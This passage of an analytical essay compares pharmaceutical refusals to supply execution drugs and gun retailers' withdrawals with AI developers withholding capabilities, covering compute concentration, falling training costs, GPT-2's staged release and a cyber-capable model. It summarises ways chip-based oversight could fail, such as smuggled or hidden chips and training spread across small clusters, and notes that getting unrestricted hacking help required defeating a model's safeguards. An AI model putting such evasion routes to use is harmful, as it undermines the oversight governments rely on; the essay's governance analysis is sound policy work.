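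Florida carried out all of them by lethal injection. It had been among the states that Pfizer's ban affected, because it used midazolam, but in 2017 it switched to another sedative, etomidate. Janssen, which had created etomidate, objected that August but could not withhold the drug because it no longer made it. In recent years the number of executions in Florida has depended mainly on how many death warrants the governor signed.

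There were 28 executions outside Florida in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to 1 December. Crediting the drug makers with that fall would be a mistake without evidence that those states lacked drugs, and so would blaming them for Florida's rise.

The drug makers' influence is clearer in how states execute people. Hospira's exit largely ended the use of thiopental, and later refusals pushed states towards compounded drugs and nitrogen. Even so, about 96% of the executions in the table used lethal injection.

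It is harder to say whether the substitutes are more painful or less reliable. In September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee, but her lawyers think the drug pooled in her arms and never reached her bloodstream. If they are right, the failure is weak evidence about the drug's quality.

### What gave the refusals their force

Hospira was the only American maker of thiopental, so it could end domestic production by itself. But prisons could use pentobarbital instead, because it also killed prisoners and survived legal challenges. Executions fell only from 46 to 43 in the year Hospira left the market, and stayed at 43 the next year. Control over supply can stop a use only if it covers every product that would serve the same purpose, and this condition would also apply to AI chips.

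Drug makers' refusals were also more effective because drugs run out and expire. A prison that bought a large stock before a refusal could not rely on it for long, and each new purchase gave the maker another chance to refuse. Nebraska's Indian thiopental was due to expire in 2012, and the state executed nobody before then.

A drug's approaching expiry date can also lead a state to speed up executions. Arkansas scheduled eight executions over eleven days in April 2017 because its midazolam was about to expire, and carried out four. In the long run, expiry only matters if new supplies are hard to get. States that had found a willing compounding pharmacy could order more, which helps explain why executions could rise again years after the original stocks had gone. Nitrogen and ammunition are even easier to replace.

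Regulation kept new suppliers from entering quickly. A conventional manufacturer needs a suitable plant and federal approval before it can sell an injectable drug. Hospira knew how to make thiopental but had no American plant that could do so. The FDA's import ban closed off foreign suppliers. Regulation was a much weaker barrier to compounding pharmacies, which do not need federal approval for each preparation. States therefore got their main substitute from these pharmacies rather than from conventional manufacturers, where the refusals worked best.

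The small size of the market seems to have kept drug makers refusing for longer than anything else did. Prisons buy few doses, so a large company loses little revenue by refusing to sell to them. It also has little reason to take over a rival's prison sales, which would bring bad publicity. Akorn kept Lundbeck's controls, and about twenty makers eventually took a similar position. In April 2026 Virginia Lawyers Weekly still described pharmaceutical companies as refusing to supply execution drugs, even though executions had reached their highest level in 16 years.

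The small market did not stop smaller suppliers from selling execution drugs. An order that is trivial to Pfizer may be worth having for a single pharmacy, especially if the law keeps the pharmacy's name secret. In its 2026 report, the Justice Department suggested authorising federal agencies to make pentobarbital for both state and federal executions, which would remove the need for a willing seller.

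## Whether concentrated computing power gives AI developers similar control

Prisons depended on drug makers because few companies could make the drugs they wanted. AI developers depend on computing power in much the same way, and it is tempting to conclude that a developer with a lot of it can keep a capability away from everyone else. The argument has three steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute.
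2. Few companies have that much.
3. So when one of those companies declines to build or release a capability, nobody else can supply it.

The first two steps are mostly true, but the third does not follow from them. Hospira and Lundbeck made the scarce drugs themselves, whereas most AI developers use chips that someone else made, and several rent them. If a developer stops using its chips, more are available to its rivals.

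### Training compute and who has it

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Later models may have used more, but developers now publish very little about their training compute.

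Runs of that size need buildings full of specialised chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use, and by 2030 a frontier model could need millions, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second by power, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks it first by computing capacity. Epoch's database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute, so it may have missed bigger sites.

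Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last column in the table is a rough calculation that assumes each H100 equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the chip's peak, and that the developer uses all its chips for one training run.

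| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Days to repeat Grok 4's training run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 24 |

No developer would really do this. The chips are spread over many sites, OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve customers, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But each of the five could finish within eight months even with a tenth of its chips. Although five is a small number, it is still too many for one company's refusal to cut off the supply.

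The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, or software that chooses posts and adverts for social media feeds. The owners of those chips could in principle use some of them to train a frontier model.

Compute may become more concentrated, which would help the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which the two companies start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total each year. They would then have about 80% within five years. If both refused to build something at that point, anyone else would find it much harder to build.

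China has much less compute than the United States, but probably enough for a single large run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. On the table's assumptions, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in six months. In practice it would take longer, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* nevertheless predicts that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, at extra cost, when they can't get Western ones.

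A developer with more compute doesn't always have the better model, either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-5 scored 2.65, Grok 4 scored 2.51 and the older GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. Epoch AI estimates reprinted in *Power & grid demand* put GPT-5's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. These are outsiders' estimates, but if they are roughly right, GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute. However, OpenAI may have needed what it learned from GPT-4.5 to build GPT-5 with so little compute.

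### Who could refuse to supply the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. They rent their chips from some of these companies and from smaller cloud providers.

If OpenAI gives up a training run and hands back the chips, their owner can rent them to another developer. The owner would probably have no trouble finding one, since the hourly price of GPUs rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. The computing capacity therefore remains available after a developer withdraws, whereas Hospira's thiopental production stopped when it left the market.

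In 2026, SpaceX made a deal of this kind when it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, an older data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal was a business decision unrelated to restraint, but if SpaceXAI had given up frontier models on principle, Anthropic could have ended up with the same chips.

A developer could instead keep paying for its chips and leave them idle. Most developers could not afford to do this. OpenAI, for example, expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Rivals would also still have all the chips they already had.

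Google has more control over the supply of computing power than any other AI developer. It holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, around three quarters of it on chips Google designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. It also rents chips to Anthropic. Google could refuse to rent to a developer whose plans it thought dangerous, while OpenAI could hardly do the same. The refused developer could then try Amazon, or a cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips, much as prisons that could not get thiopental turned to pentobarbital.

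There are fewer companies further up the supply chain. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip quickly enough to keep it busy, and for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the tiny circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the lithography machines. If either refused to supply the AI industry, it would stop or greatly slow the flow of chips.

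These companies have little reason to do so, however. Pfizer could refuse to sell to prisons because prisons bought so little. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, so turning away even one of them would be very costly. Chip makers also sell general-purpose equipment and usually don't know which training run will produce a dangerous capability, and often the developer doesn't know either.

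Even if a chip maker refused, its past customers would still have their chips. Unlike a prison's stock of drugs, AI chips last for years. They also become more useful as training methods improve, because their owner can train a better model on the same hardware.

### Running a finished model

Compute is mainly a barrier to training. Barnett estimates that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model, but that the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. After training, the developer's control therefore depends much more on keeping the weights secret. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

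The number of chips a user needs depends on the task. OpenAI has around a billion users, and a company that stole its weights to compete with ChatGPT would need many chips to serve them. A criminal group looking for flaws in one hospital's software would need far fewer.

This could change if developers rely more on inference scaling, which means running a model for longer on each problem to get better results. A capability might then need so much computing that only the owner of a large cluster could use it, even if someone stole or published the weights.

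### The access effect and the performance effect

The barrier to training also gets lower with time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how good a model the developer can make with those operations. The model's performance, p, is then

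p = f_a(f_h(i))

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper from year to year, because chips do more computation per dollar and researchers find better ways to train models. Training a program to recognise images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can do things nobody could do before.

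Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three groups: large compute investors, mid-sized companies and individuals. At first, nobody can train a model with some new capability. The large investors are the first to manage it, the mid-sized companies follow after further improvements, and individuals eventually do too. By then the large investors have much better models, but everyone has the original capability.

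For a company that withholds a dangerous capability, the access effect is the main problem. If a weaker model can break into a hospital's computers, a leading developer's better model helps only if somebody uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

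Only companies that keep training benefit from the performance effect. A developer that withholds a capability by stopping training will eventually lose its lead, and then its decisions about what to release will matter less.

Leaders also lose their advantage when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost no accuracy and smaller developers can catch up. Voice cloning may be heading the same way, since a better copy adds little once listeners cannot tell a copy from the real voice.

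Some worrying capabilities don't need much compute. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar tools could be important in developing biological weapons. A company with a hundred thousand GPUs has no special power to withhold such a model, because training one takes so little compute.

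Their basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, but the largest developers have raised theirs much faster than others have. It also assumes that everyone learns about better training methods at the same time, although developers increasingly keep them secret. Faster spending growth and secrecy both help the leaders stay ahead of smaller companies. The basic model also leaves out the publication of an AI model's weights, which has the opposite effect because anyone who downloads them can skip the training.

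Later evidence suggests the big spenders have not pulled far ahead of each other. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored within about 0.2 points of each other on their capability scale. Frontier capability was rising by 0.55 points a year, which puts the tenth-best model about four months behind the best.

### How fast the barrier falls

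If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is

T = ln 10 / ln r

Estimates of r vary widely. A 2024 study by Ho and others put it at about 3 for 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave a central estimate of 6. Later that month, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave figures of 16 and 60, from two ways of averaging the same data. That post came from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours strict limits on advanced AI.

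| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after one year, starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3× | Ho and others' 2024 study | 2.1 years | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |

A company with a tenth of the compute that a capability first required would therefore have to wait between about seven months and two years if it bought no more chips. A company with a hundredth would wait twice as long. But most companies buy more chips. If the compute of the company with a tenth tripled every year, as the world's total did in 2025, its wait at the 6× rate would fall from 1.3 years to under ten months.

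The leading developers do not face these waits because they already have enough chips to match one another. Their delay depends on how long they take to work out the method and finish a training run.

Ho and colleagues got their figure of 6 by assuming that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is how good its methods are. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ only in training compute, so differences in their capability show the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

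The answer depends heavily on the rate k, which is estimated from only three families of models. The two older families give rates of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50, and at a rate of 1 the barrier would never fall. When they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

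MIRI estimated the yearly fall in the training compute needed more directly. For each score on an index of common AI tests, its post tracks the least compute that had been enough to reach that score, using models from 2023 to 2025, and fits a line through those points. The estimates for individual scores range from a factor of about 2 to nearly 30,000 per year, so it is hard to put much weight on any one average.

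A critic made this point in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The critic also suspected that the result came mainly from two models that had used a great deal of compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got estimates of 44 and 16, and the critic accepted that this objection was wrong. But the critic still thought the estimate was too high, because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to do well on the tests, and because newer models often use more of their compute after training, which the method does not count.

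The author forecast a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200. A tenfold fall takes more than three years at a rate of 2 and about five months at 200. The critic's forecast for one test score implied a rate of about 13, so by the end the two forecasts were fairly close.

Lower estimates also have some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three others, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, all of about 3- or 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. A several-fold gain each year seems likely, but nobody yet knows whether a follower with a tenth of the compute will need eight months or two years.

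The historical rates may also overstate how quickly others would match a capability that a developer withholds. Followers catch up quickly partly by distilling leading models, and Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to better algorithms. Outsiders who cannot use a model at all cannot get data from it, so they will probably take longer to match it. They may still hear that it exists, though, and knowing that a capability is possible makes it much easier to justify spending money to develop it.

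### Using the chokepoint while it lasts

The best reply is that the first developers to reach a capability do control it for a while, since only one to three companies may be able to supply it for a few months. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a large developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. They want developers to use this period to test their models thoroughly and share what they find with governments.

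The first developer to reach a capability has real control over it, but that control ends when a second company reaches it, even if the first still has more chips than anyone else. A joint refusal by all the leading developers, which none of them can bring about alone, would last longer because the next group of companies would have to wait for the compute requirement to fall or buy many more chips.

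Governments can also restrict chips, and the United States already limits exports of advanced AI chips to China. CSIS describes these controls as an attempt to slow China's development of advanced AI by limiting its access to compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* covers only part of the world's capacity. The United States had about 75% of the computing power it covers, and China had 15%.

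China cannot easily make up the difference itself, partly because Huawei, which designs its own AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory to use as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But the controls depend on Washington's willingness to keep them. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

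Chip controls seem to limit how much AI a country can run more than they limit how good its best model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute. The prediction about models looks a little early, since the best open-weight models were still some months behind in 2026, but that gap is small compared with the gap in chips.

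Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers how governments could entirely lose the ability to use chips to restrain AI. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments would bring all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, restrict research that would weaken the ban, and let rival states check that they were complying.

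He identifies four ways in which this could become impossible:

- Too many chips could end up in places that nobody can monitor. Smugglers might hide them, or states that expected a ban might stockpile them in advance. Some chips may already be in military data centres that no government wants inspectors to visit.
- The compute limit could stop working, because developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute or to spread one training run over many small clusters.
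- Somebody could train a dangerous model before the ban begins.
- Governments could lose the political will. The public may come to depend on AI, AI companies may lobby against restraint, and a war between the United States and China would end any hope of mutual inspections.

The second problem gets worse at the rates in the table. Suppose the least compute that can train a dangerous model is slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments set the limit at 10²⁶. At the 6× rate, they would have to lower it to 10²⁵ after 1.3 years and to 10²⁴ after 2.6. Each time, inspectors would have to check smaller clusters, spread among more owners. This is why Barnett's plan limits research as well as training. The research limits would probably be the hardest part to enforce, since a researcher needs much less space than a data centre and can move abroad.

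Barnett thinks improvements in algorithms are almost impossible to reverse and the spread of chips is difficult to reverse, so he wants governments to start now with cheaper measures. They could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent chips in the cloud instead of owning them. They could also use export controls to keep chipmaking equipment from spreading.

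He does not say when the option will disappear, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Officials who are not already worried about catastrophic AI may find that a weak reason to act early. But tracking chips costs far less than stopping AI development, and it would also help governments enforce their existing export controls.

His third problem affects developers that train a powerful model and then withhold it. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and a developer cannot reliably prove that it has deleted them all. Other governments would have to trust the developer or monitor even small clusters in case someone was running a copy. So for Barnett's purposes, a company would have to decline to train a dangerous model, because declining to release it would be too late.

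## Rivals that offer the same thing within months

Several AI developers have enough chips to match one another, so a developer that withholds a capability can keep it off the market only until a rival supplies it. American gun retailing is a useful extreme case because rivals already stocked the withheld product.

### Guns and ammunition

Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling assault-style rifles in two steps. In 2012, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, it removed the AR-15, a light semi-automatic rifle, from its Dick's-branded stores, according to CBS News' *Corporations and guns*. Its better-known announcement came in February 2018, after the Parkland shooting. It removed assault-style rifles from only 35 more stores, those of its Field & Stream chain, and stopped selling guns to customers under 21, as Wahba reported in *Dick’s CEO Says Its Assault Rifle Ban Will Weigh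 On Sales* (2018).

Ed Stack, the chief executive, told CBS News that he had expected to lose $250 million in sales and had lost about that much. Bloomberg put the loss at about $150 million, or 1.7% of annual revenue, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Dick's Sporting Goods reports $150 million in lost sales*. *How Dick's sporting goods is building a post-gun future* (Wahba, 2019) put it at about $300 million for 2018. Rifles probably account for only part of each figure, since CBS News links the loss to the age limit and hunters who came in for a gun used to buy other things too.

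Wahba writes that the lost customers went to chains such as Cabela's and Bass Pro and to "countless local dealers". That doesn't show how many people who wanted a rifle gave up on buying one.

Walmart stopped selling AR-15s and similar rifles in 2015. On 3 September 2019, a month after a gunman killed 22 people in its El Paso store, it announced that it would also stop selling handgun ammunition and some rifle ammunition, including the .223 and 5.56 calibres that fit military-style rifles. In a letter to staff, Walmart's chief executive predicted that the company's share of the ammunition market would fall from around 20% to between 6% and 9% (McMillon, 2019, *McMillon to Associates*).

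Walmart was thus giving up 11 to 14 percentage points of the market. How much less ammunition Americans would buy depended on what its customers did next:

fall in total sales = share given up × fraction of those customers who do not buy elsewhere

If nine in ten of them went to another shop, total sales would fall by 1.1% to 1.4%, and if all of them did, sales would not fall at all. The actual fall is unknown, but other retailers were working to keep it small.

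One of them was Sportsman's Warehouse, a hunting and outdoor chain with 103 stores. In the *Q3 2019 Sportsmans Warehouse Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2019), chief executive Jon Barker estimated that Walmart was giving up $250–300 million of sales a year nationwide and called this a "nice market opportunity". All the chain's stores were within 20 miles of a Walmart, and about a dozen practically shared a car park with one. Barker had already begun to adjust his orders for 2020.

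Walmart's exit even made ammunition cheaper for a while, because the company chose to sell its remaining stock first. Barker said that from mid-November it was selling that stock at heavily reduced prices. A firm that wants to keep a product out of people's hands should probably not sell off its inventory at a discount. Dick's was more consistent, turning about $5 million worth of its last rifles into scrap metal.

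Sportsman's Warehouse also bought eight Field & Stream hunting shops from Dick's for about $29 million and reopened them under its own name in October 2019. Soon after the Parkland announcement, the journalist Eric Smith had reported that Sportsman's Warehouse expected to gain market share in firearms as its competitors cut back. The number of guns it sold rose by 3.3% in the second quarter of 2019 and 3.9% in the third. The growth is modest and may have other causes, such as new stores and a better website, but it is in the direction Barker expected.

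National supply shows no sign of a shortage. NSSF's *Estimated Modern Sporting Rifles in the United States 1990* (2022), from the gun industry's trade association, estimates how many AR- and AK-type rifles companies made for or imported into the American market each year:

| Year | Rifles added to the market |
|---|---:|
| 2017 | 1,564,000 |
| 2018 | 1,956,000 |
| 2019 | 1,848,000 |
| 2020 | 2,798,000 |

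These are estimates of production and imports, not shop sales, and they vary widely from year to year. The total nearly halved between 2013 and 2014, for instance, so a small effect from Dick's decision would not be visible in them. The rifles it scrapped were also too few to show up. Even if they were worth only $500 each, there would have been about 10,000 of them, or half of one per cent of the number that entered the market in 2018.

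### Why a large retailer had so little power

Stack wrote in his autobiography that Dick's had been one of the country's four biggest firearms sellers. But independent dealers sold more than two thirds of all guns, according to *Q2 2019 Sportsmans Warehouse Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2019). Walmart sold only about 2%, according to Fortune (2019).

Even a retailer with half the market would deny its customers very little by refusing to stock a rifle if other shops could order more. Customers would mainly have to travel further, and perhaps pay more. The other shops sell the same rifle from the same manufacturer, which can ship more to them. They need no new factory, licence or skill to sell it, and a customer needs only one shop that does.

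Hospira was in a much stronger position because it was the only American maker of thiopental. The equivalent in the gun trade would be a refusal by the gun manufacturers, of which there are many.

Dick's refusal therefore delayed most buyers only trivially, by about as long as it takes to drive to another gun shop. It may have mattered for a few, such as someone who wanted a gun on impulse, or a 19-year-old in a place where other dealers were far away or had adopted the same age limit. Stack did not claim much more than this. When people told him his policies would not stop mass shootings, he said they were probably right, but that saving one life would be worth it.

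### GPT-2

An AI developer with a new model usually has more time, because its rivals have to build their own. GPT-2 is the best-known early example.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs. The company feared that people would misuse it, for example to generate fake news stories, so it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, and published a version with 124 million. OpenAI then released larger versions, and published the full model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

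OpenAI called this a staged release. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it explains that it left time between stages for studying the risks and benefits as the models got bigger. It also gave some outside researchers access as partners. In August, after releasing a version with 774 million weights, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller version changed its mind. Unlike Dick's, OpenAI expected to eventually supply the product it was holding back.

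*OpenGPT-2*, by Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, made a model of the same size available for anyone to download in August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling.

The students started from the code for Grover, a similar model from another research group, and changed it to follow GPT-2's training method. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected their own. Like OpenAI, they used web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping links with more than three upvotes. They then removed duplicates, non-English text, and very short documents. On most test collections, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

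The students put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers with questions about the model but had not succeeded, so they replicated it without the company's help.

They justified publishing with a version of the "someone else will" argument. Since two beginners had reproduced the model, they argued, a great many other people could too, and keeping their copy private would protect nobody. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them as well. The first argument is stronger here than usual because they had tested it themselves. But people who can reproduce a model may not bother to, and a spammer who would not have spent months and $50,000 on a copy could now download one for free.

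By November, OpenAI had concluded that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that the model could be fine-tuned for misuse, and that machine-written text was hard to detect. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build such models without waiting for a release.

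There are at least three possible explanations for the lack of observed misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, the staged release may have given people time to prepare, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. The replication, a model of about the same quality, was freely available for more than two months before OpenAI's final release, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of harm. That makes it somewhat more likely that the model was never very dangerous, although two months is a short test.

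Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. His institute had also released Grover in stages. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice. He thought AI developers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. On that view, withholding GPT-2 could be useful even if it prevented no harm.

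### Claude Mythos Preview

The danger was easier to see seven years later. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

Anthropic gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a consortium of organisations it had selected to use the model for defence. They were meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

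Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox are the clearest example of how a partner used the time. But Mozilla was unusually well placed, because it writes the browser itself and can send updates directly to its users. A hospital that relies on old software from a defunct company could not have done much in the same period, even with access to the model.

A rival caught up quickly by one measure. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched that result in May.

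Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models were equally good, even though their scores were identical. A model that scores 3 out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Attacking a network is also a different task from finding an unknown flaw in a browser, and OpenAI's model could have matched Anthropic's at only one of them. Still, GPT-5.5 was clearly in the same range about a month later.

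OpenAI could hardly have planned, trained and tested a frontier model in that month, so it was almost certainly working on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced anything. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have slowed that separate project, though withdrawing a released product may force a rival that is copying it to start again.

The May result also shows when a second developer had the capability, not when the public could use it. A government institute may be able to test a version that refuses less than the one customers get. Even in September, five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's restrictions on its flagship model, Astra, meant that an ordinary customer could not get unrestricted hacking help from it without defeating its safeguards.

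An attacker who wanted an equivalent model without safeguards would probably have had to wait for one with open weights. If open-weight models kept to the four-to-seven-month lag the Institute has measured, one that matched Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November.

The defenders' chances depend heavily on which of these dates ended their head start. At the rates in Commey's illustrative example, a one-month head start succeeds about 18% of the time and a six-month one about 60%. If GPT-5.5's refusals held up well against attackers, Anthropic's partners had closer to the longer period.

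### How long the three refusals lasted

| Product | Withheld from | Earliest match | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault-style rifles at Dick's | 2012 and 2018 | Already on sale at other shops | A trip to another shop |
| Full GPT-2 | February 2019 | Brown students' copy, August 2019 | About six months |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | About one month before a rival had a similar capability; probably four to seven before open weights |

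These delays end at the first match that outsiders could observe, so the actual delays may have been shorter. A government or a wealthy company could have built a copy of GPT-2 in secret well before August 2019, and OpenAI may have had GPT-5.5's hacking skills for some time before the Institute's test.

GPT-2 stayed out of rival developers' reach longer than Mythos Preview did, although it was far easier to reproduce. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 he could train an equally good model for about $73, in three hours on a single machine.

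This is probably because hardly anyone was trying in 2019. A model that wrote plausible paragraphs could make little money, and the date of a rival release depended on just two students. By 2026 several companies were spending billions of dollars on models with much the same abilities. When rivals are already working on a capability, the delay depends mostly on how far behind they are, rather than on how long the capability would take to build from nothing. Among the leading developers, that gap is usually a few months at most.

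To judge the value of withholding a capability, a developer therefore needs to know what its competitors are working on as well as how hard its own model was to build. Competitors try to keep that work secret.

### The prisoner's dilemma

If a developer's refusal lasts only until its rivals catch up, the obvious remedy is for the rivals to hold back too. Many people in the industry think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

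Suppose two developers, A and B, can each release a dangerous capability or hold it back. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too, or 5 by releasing and taking B's customers. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

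In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios. They had some reason to think so, since Google, for instance, kept releasing models while Anthropic was delaying its own. In 2023 an open letter asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none did so because none could be confident that the others would follow.

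The gun trade was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer joint restraint to unrestrained competition. Sportsman's Warehouse wanted Walmart's customers and had no wish for every retailer to sell fewer guns, so no amount of trust or monitoring would have persuaded it to hold back too. At least some AI developers, by contrast, say they would like to slow down if the others did.

**Repeated dealings.** The table describes a single choice, but AI developers release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each developer holds back as long as the other does, and releases everything from then on if the other breaks ranks. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a developer cares about the next round compared with this one, allowing for the chance that there will be no next round. Holding back for ever is worth

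3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

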